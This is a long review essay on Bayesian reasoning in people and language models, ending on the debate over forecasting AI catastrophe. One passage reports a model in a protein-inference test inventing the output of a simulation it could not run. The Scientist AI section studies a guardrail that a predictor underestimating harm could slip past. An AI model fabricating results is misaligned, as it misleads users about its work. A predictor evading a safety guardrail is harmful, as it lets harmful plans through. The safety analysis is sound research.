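Base-rate neglect leads people to answer a definite question wrongly, whereas the conjunction fallacy is a case of pure incoherence. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. However, Arkes, Gigerenzer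 and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature and found little evidence that people whose judgments are incoherent lose money or fare worse in other ways.

People do much better on some everyday questions. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 students to predict a total from a partial figure, such as how long a 39-year-old man will live, or how much a film will earn in total given its earnings so far. The Bayesian calculation uses the real distribution of totals as the prior. It divides the prior probability of each possible total by that total, because someone who comes across a case at a random moment is less likely to catch a long one at any particular point. The prediction is the median of the resulting posterior.

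This gives different rules for different quantities. Lifespans cluster around a typical value, so the best prediction for a young man is close to that value and rises only as his age approaches it. A few films earn vastly more than the rest, so the best prediction of a film's total takings is its takings so far multiplied by a constant. The students' median answers followed both patterns closely. They overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, but their answers followed the pattern expected of someone who believed reigns were longer than they were. A separate group, asked directly about the length of a typical reign, also overestimated it.

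These were medians over many people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that a crowd could produce equally good medians if each member remembered only two examples and used a simple rule of thumb. The original medians are good evidence that groups of people have learned the statistics of films and lifespans, but weaker evidence that each person carries out a Bayesian calculation.

Bowers and Davis (2012) objected more broadly, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, that a theorist who can choose the prior, the likelihoods and the penalties for error after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They also complained that researchers rarely compared Bayesian models with simpler alternatives. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied the same year, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, that Bayesian theory is a framework for stating hypotheses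 about the mind, that each model makes predictions that can fail, and that they don't claim people are optimal. This is a fair defence of the research, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a good fit shows the mind is Bayesian. A good fit is stronger evidence when researchers measure the prior separately, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did for the pharaohs' reigns.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes an explanation for both the successes and the failures. People estimate a probability by calling a few cases to mind and counting. Because a small sample can mislead, they then move the estimate towards one half, as if they had seen a few extra cases on each side. Suppose they add one case on each side. If they judge an event with a probability of 5% from ten samples, their average estimate is (0.5 + 1)/12, or 12.5%. If they judge a conjunction with a probability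 of 4% from only four samples, because conjunctions are harder to imagine, their average estimate is (0.16 + 1)/6, or about 19%, so on average the less likely event gets the higher estimate. Moving towards one half reduces the average error of estimates from small samples, provided that extreme probabilities aren't too common. So a mind with little time can become more accurate by a method that also makes it incoherent. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between a law and a tool, but it also means that coherence is a poor guide to how well such a mind is reasoning.

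### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical model of this. If a hidden topic or format shapes each training document, a language model must learn to infer that topic or format to predict the next word well. Given a prompt of several examples, it infers what they have in common and continues the text to match.

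Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this idea. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin. It could predict the next toss immediately, or it could first generate 25 more tosses and then predict as if they were real. The two predictions should agree on average, because the generated tosses carry no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and the predictions of any Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses doesn't matter must satisfy it.

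Most of the models, which ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4, passed when they generated 25 tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were much more common with 100 generated tosses. When the data were draws from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from prompts isn't Bayesian. They also observed that a small chance of error at each step adds up. If the chance is 1% per toss, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. The results of the longer tests may therefore reflect unreliability more than how a model treats evidence.

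These models are now old, but a follow-up, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a similar drift in ordinary question answering. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and could see its earlier answers, its average probabilities shifted over the first five or so answers and then settled.

The property also gives a test of reasoning. If a Bayesian's credence is 80%, further thought may raise or lower it, but the 80% alone should not predict which. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as they reasoned about forecasting questions, controversial opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each step favoured a given answer. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, beliefs that started higher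 tended to move up more, so the models' first impressions grew stronger. The effect was smallest in forecasting.

On the forecasting questions, the combinations in which beliefs moved more predictably also produced worse forecasts. As predictability increased, the trend line went from slightly better than a constant guess of 50% to worse. He and colleagues didn't establish such a link for paper acceptance, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy. Predictable movement doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since strengthening first impressions improves accuracy when they are too weak.

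### Coherence and accuracy in newer models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent language models follow the law of total probability. In one problem, several sources, including a newspaper that may be careful or careless, have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Given the records, the probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one implied by its other answers.

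The table gives the gaps and errors in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. An error is the distance between the model's direct answer and the correct one.

| Model | Average gap | Average error | Error when the gap is at most 0.1 | Error when the gap is over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
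| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly perfect on simpler problems that stated every number. They did worst when the evidence came in words such as "usually" and the question combined several claims. Haiku's average gap reached 0.80 on these problems, and Gemini tended to rate the combined claim lower than its other answers implied, which is the opposite of the conjunction fallacy.

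Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because the gap can never exceed the two answers' combined error. The relation is still useful, because anyone can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer. But a model can be coherent and still inaccurate. Gemini and GLM had equal average gaps, yet Gemini's average error was much larger, and even the most coherent model had an error about four times its gap. (Some of the error comes from guessing what number "usually" stands for.) Breaking the question into parts didn't reliably improve accuracy. Depending on the model, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases.

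Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from consistent disagreement. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several attempts would reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted across all three wordings.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to forecasting questions. They checked whether two descriptions of one event got the same probability, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, and whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, in almost every test more than half of the sets of answers contained a violation. When they answered the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. These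 results look much worse than Potash's, but Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, and tested older or smaller models.

The main experiments by Filbry and colleagues were about updating. In one, a model played Twenty Questions, trying to identify one of 40 animals. No outside source gives the probability of each answer for each animal, so they calculated what the model should believe from the model's own judgements of those probabilities. In the other, the model had to identify an invented protein from a list of eight by choosing among six experiments. The prompt gave all the probabilities, so there was one correct posterior.

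Without a reasoning mode, all five models departed widely from Bayes' rule in both games. In a smaller example with four proteins, one measurement was about 29 times as likely for the first protein as for its only serious rival. The first protein's correct posterior probability was 96.7%. Gemma gave it 64.3% when answering immediately and 96.7% when it could reason first.

The mistakes also affected which experiments the models chose. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments and updated exactly. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true answer was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below the program's. With reasoning, the gap shrank for all three models that could use it, and Gemma matched the program in the protein game. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for about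 ten questions.

A harder version of the protein game had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly tried to use a random simulation but had no way to run one, so it made up the output. In one example it gave a protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of exactly zero, though their correct probabilities added up to 42%. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation, came within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct posterior for every protein, and matched the Bayesian program at choosing experiments.

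Potash found that longer reasoning about the same question did not change how coherent a model was. This need not conflict with the previous finding, because all of Potash's models could reason. Models appear to need enough reasoning to do the calculation, but not to benefit from more.

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read a model's estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from its internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than what the model stated when asked. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by acting optimally on these estimates than it did with its own choices.

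In the protein game and Potash's problems, the researchers could compute the correct answers because they supplied the hypotheses and a complete model of how each one produces evidence. The results show that a capable language model can carry out Bayesian inference once somebody has set up the problem. They don't test whether it can notice that the true hypothesis is missing. Twenty Questions comes closer to testing this, since the model must think of the animals itself, but the calculation checks only whether the model's beliefs are consistent with one another.

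### Training a predictor towards the posterior

Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether to build Bayesian methods into large models, usually by averaging over many possible settings of a network's weights instead of using one. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* that this would improve estimates of uncertainty and let models learn from less data. Critics point to the computation it requires in models with billions of weights. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) also found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that predictions from the true posterior were often worse than those from ordinary training.

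In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian prediction as a way to make AI safe. Their project, Scientist AI, is led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and responds to the worry that a system trained to imitate people or win their approval may acquire goals of its own. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Most of its training text would take the form "this person claimed X", with the truth of X as a separate unknown. The predictor could answer a question directly or average over possible explanations, and training would penalise inconsistencies among the explanations' probabilities. Potash designed the test above with this proposal in mind.

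Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. The danger is then a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, so that the guardrail lets a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

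Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, at any level of training loss (the score that training is meant to reduce). C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors, and that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would cause serious harm only if it wrongly approved 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume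 independence, but one blind spot about manipulation could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and R would then be far larger. Nobody can calculate R or C directly for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't show that R is small.

The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior's estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this posterior can be inaccurate because of a bad prior, too little data or a wrong set of hypotheses, and leave open whether it would detect the relevant hazards. This is the realizability problem again. If no hypothesis in the prior describes a hazard, even a perfect predictor will give it no weight, so the guardrail will release the answer and the predictor will still count as safe under the theorem.

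## Forecasting records and the dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe

Researchers could compute the right probabilities for invented proteins and textile plants, but nobody can do that for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. People still publish estimates, and politicians quote them. Whether those estimates deserve any weight depends largely on how well forecasters have done on questions that already have answers, and on whether that record is relevant to AI catastrophe.

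### Numbers for events that happen only once

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Part of his argument is that numbers communicate likelihood more precisely than words. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but only reaching Andromeda would need new physics. Marking such differences in words takes more and more phrases, and listeners have to guess what each one means. "Unlikely" could describe either a 5% or a 25% chance of a Mars landing, though a space agency might act quite differently on each.

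The stronger part of Alexander's argument is about track records. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment. Things they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relies on their numbers will do better over the years than one who adds five points to each. Alexander sees no reason to call such a number anything other than the chance of the event if it can be used in every way as one.

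Large datasets mostly support the claim about calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, where events happened roughly as often as the forecasts implied. *Research from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky 2026, in Hebrew) reports that the same study also found consistent errors by topic, with forecasts too high on military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low on elections.

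Questions that can resolve early also distort the record. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" tomorrow but can't resolve "no" until 2040, so a record compiled today contains too many yeses. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 435,259 forecasts on the website Metaculus and found that including events that resolved early raised the measured frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

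Good forecasting records support using numbers more than they support strong Bayesianism. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called the top performers in his forecasting tournaments "superforecasters". Tim Minto, one of the very best, made hundreds of updated forecasts without once using Bayes' theorem. Tetlock calls Minto a Bayesian in spirit. The machine-learning researcher vmasrani replies in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that this spirit is just the habit of correcting one's errors.

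Alexander also argues that a probability needn't show how much the speaker knows. Heads on the next toss gets 50% whether a coin is fair or of unknown bias, but the two credences respond differently to evidence. After ten heads, the fair coin still gets 50%, while someone who began by considering all biases of the other coin equally likely should now give heads a probability of 11/12. A policymaker who hears only "50%" can't tell which kind of credence it is. Alexander's remark that someone with no knowledge should put AI catastrophe at 50% is weaker still, because it depends on counting only two possibilities. Someone who counts extinction by AI, extinction by other causes and survival would put it at one third.

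### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can, in principle, be given a probability. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they dispute whether anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is reliable enough to justify public policy. They don't mind if companies or private people use such estimates. But they argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens people who reject the forecast, and owes them reasons they can examine.

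An insurer can use a reference class, such as past accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Astronomers can supplement a reference class with theory. They can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than anyone has seen from how frequency falls with size across thousands of small asteroid impacts, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no theory of this kind. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers rely on listing in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can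 do for a general-purpose AI. The European Union asks developers in its code of practice for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

A large dataset isn't enough for a reliable estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extended the trend from over 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. If the trend line bent down very slightly beyond the data, the probability would be at least a thousand times smaller.

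Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, theviolethour argues that a good short-term record supports long-range forecasts only if there is reason to think that similar mechanisms drive both. Wars meet this condition because leaders tend to go to war for recurring reasons. But a good record doesn't supply hypotheses that the forecaster lacks. On AI, theviolethour compares us to someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, and who would do better to ask about them than to start calculating odds.

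Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay replied that, given the uncertainty, policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a fair objection, because the claim that restrictions would backfire is itself a forecast with no reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, but that is a political principle and doesn't make the risk any smaller.

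### How many questions would expose an overestimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a mathematical example to argue that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "empirically undetectable". Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster G knows them too but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would each need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better log score, which grades each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, they would each need about a trillion.

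These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so that most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1%, and that luck cancels out. The following calculation is approximate and does not come from their essay. Let e be G's minimum, here 0.01. When the true probability p is below e, F's expected advantage is close to p ln(p/e) + e − p. Integrating over p from 0 to e gives, per question asked,

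mean advantage ≈ e²/4

standard deviation ≈ e/2

After N questions F's expected lead is N × e²/4, and the standard deviation of the lead is √N × e/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the first is about 1.645 times the second, so

N ≈ (1.645 × 2/e)² ≈ 110,000

Only about 1,100 of these have a true probability below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing. The same method gives about 80,000 questions for the Brier score.

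Larger errors show up sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If the first forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens.

So it is possible to detect such overestimates, but nobody has hundreds of independent, resolved questions that resemble AI extinction. Accurate forecasts of rare coups or bank failures would show that a forecaster is good with small probabilities, but not that they understand AI.

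Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score encourages inflated estimates, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they have in mind. Someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5%, which is also what the axioms require. Narayanan and Kapoor note in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, and suggest that the median might be closer to what people intuitively consider a true belief.

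### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to collect these estimates from June to October 2022, when it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading each other. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the institute reported that few participants changed their minds.

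| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause (median) | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI (median) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| AI progress that occurred, average of four questions | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The 3% is the AI experts' median, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. How the question is asked can matter even more. In a separate survey of college graduates, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2% when the institute asked for a percentage. When it gave the same group examples such as death by lightning and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. Experts who had thought about the subject for years would probably change their answers less, but nobody tested them this way during the tournament.

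By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compared the outcomes with the forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. If the four AI results were independent, Bayes' rule would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, because all four depend on general progress in language models, so the real ratio is much smaller. The results are also much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would kill everyone than about how fast AI is advancing. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million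 from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so it did not show whose extinction estimates to trust. The organisers had expected difficulties, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find.

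AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters on short-run questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points, a statistical tie, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) finds much the same on the institute's own benchmark, though the institute last polled superforecasters in 2024. Some of that benchmark's questions include a market price. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark's scores, reports that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the price they had been shown.

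There is no record to check forecasts of extinction from AI against, whether they come from bots or people. But a bot can answer 1,100 questions about rare events in a day, so comparing F and G is at least practical for machines.

### Aumann's theorem and deference

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the failure to converge "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents". The puzzle comes from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Under the theorem, two people who have the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must have the same current credence in a proposition if their credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

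For example, Anna and Ben both start at 50% that a patient is ill, and each privately runs an independent test. A positive result is three times as likely if the patient is ill, and a negative result is three times as likely if the patient is not. Anna gets a positive and moves to 75%, while Ben gets a negative and moves to 25%. Once they exchange their probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 50%. If both tests had been positive, both would have said 75% and then moved to 90%. The theorem therefore doesn't require people to average their probabilities.

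The most important assumption is the common prior, which coherence doesn't require. One forecaster may start from the fact that the world has never ended, and another from what humans have done to less intelligent species, so they could share every fact and still disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

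Each person must also trust the other to be honest and to reason correctly, and the tournament wasn't a good place to build that trust. Participants mostly argued with strangers in written comments, under usernames, and about half of the experts dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of embarrassing feedback. They also found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Exchanging probabilities and arguments for months may therefore fail to resolve a disagreement, though this doesn't refute Bayesianism as an ideal.

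Some people infer from Aumann that one should move most of the way to the average opinion of experts or of equally informed people. Yudkowsky calls this rule modest epistemology and attacks it in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). The rule doesn't settle whose opinions to count, and it ignores what a person may know about how the others reached theirs. Yudkowsky would look at incentives instead. An amateur shouldn't expect to outguess the price of Microsoft shares, because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. But officials at the Bank of Japan had no similar financial incentive to improve monetary policy. Yudkowsky sided with outside economists who thought the bank was keeping money too tight, and considered them vindicated when the economy picked up after the bank changed course in 2013.

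A single success chosen by the person who had it is weak evidence. The argument about incentives is stronger. It implies that a median forecast for 2100 deserves less deference than a share price, because nobody will profit from getting the forecast right. The argument applies equally to Yudkowsky's own confident predictions of catastrophe.

### Deciding without a single probability

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, reject these estimates outright. Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. So nobody can predict a future that depends on such discoveries, and Deutsch calls the attempt prophecy. Critical rationalists also deny that a credence measures how good an explanation is. Kepler's laws imply that planets move, so they can't be more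 probable than that bare claim, but they are far more valuable.

vmasrani applies this to the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from roughly even odds, based on expert opinion, that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Another expert could reply "0.00001%", and nobody would learn anything from the exchange. On this view a policymaker should invent options, invite criticism of each one and choose whichever survives. A friend of vmasrani's who was wondering whether to quit a job did better to think of going part-time than to calculate the value of staying and leaving. vmasrani still supports work on AI risk, because the case for doing nothing didn't survive criticism.

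The advice about inventing options is good, and the theorems behind Bayesianism don't help with that. But Popper's argument only rules out predicting what a discovery will contain. It doesn't rule out predicting that one will come. The formula that extended trends in the tournament used no information about future science and did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Criticism also relies on judgements of likelihood. vmasrani imagines a president who hears that an alien craft is approaching and dismisses the idea of alerting banana plantations because it wouldn't accomplish anything. The president is judging what is likely to help, even without putting a number on it.

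In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revive Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty to which no justified probability can be attached, now called Knightian uncertainty. One of their examples is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. At a meeting before the raid, advisers gave Barack Obama probabilities from about 30% to 95% that bin Laden was there. Obama called it fifty-fifty, which Kay and King take to mean that he didn't know. They think a policymaker should ask what is going on, build the best available account of it, and prefer plans that would still work if the account is wrong. For AI, that might mean being able to shut systems down and to recover from many kinds of failure. But no government can prepare for everything, so it has to judge which surprises are likely enough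 to prepare for. Obama presumably would not have ordered the raid if he had thought there was only a 2% chance that bin Laden was there. Kay and King's argument is more persuasive for a forecast about 2100 than for the raid, where analysts at least knew what the possibilities were.

Philosophers who favour imprecise credences would use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the risk of AI extinction is above 1%, and a policymaker's range runs from 0.38% to 3%. Under a cautious rule, the policymaker considers the worst case and adopts the measure. A permissive rule allows either choice. The policymaker should then do whatever the whole range supports, fund research that might narrow it, and leave the remaining choices to open political argument. The philosopher Adam Elga objects with a pair of bets. One loses $10 if some proposition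 is true and wins $15 if it's false, and the other does the reverse. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% could refuse each bet because it looks bad at one end of the range, although taking both guarantees $5. Defenders reply that a person who knows both bets are coming can plan to take both. This answers the objection, but a more common problem is that a range that honestly reflects uncertainty about AI catastrophe may be so wide that it supports almost any choice.

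Other philosophers doubt that we can compare the long-run effects of our actions at all. Helping someone across a road slightly changes the traffic, and so eventually which people are born. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that such effects needn't worry us when we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. The hard cases are those with serious reasons on both sides that don't cancel out, and restrictions on AI may be one. They might give safety researchers more time, or they might let a less careful developer take the lead, and either result could matter for centuries. Some who take this view would have policymakers decide based on foreseeable effects, while others would keep options open until researchers learn more. Even a policymaker who is clueless about the far future has reason to take AI risk seriously, because a catastrophe within a few decades would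 kill people who are alive now.
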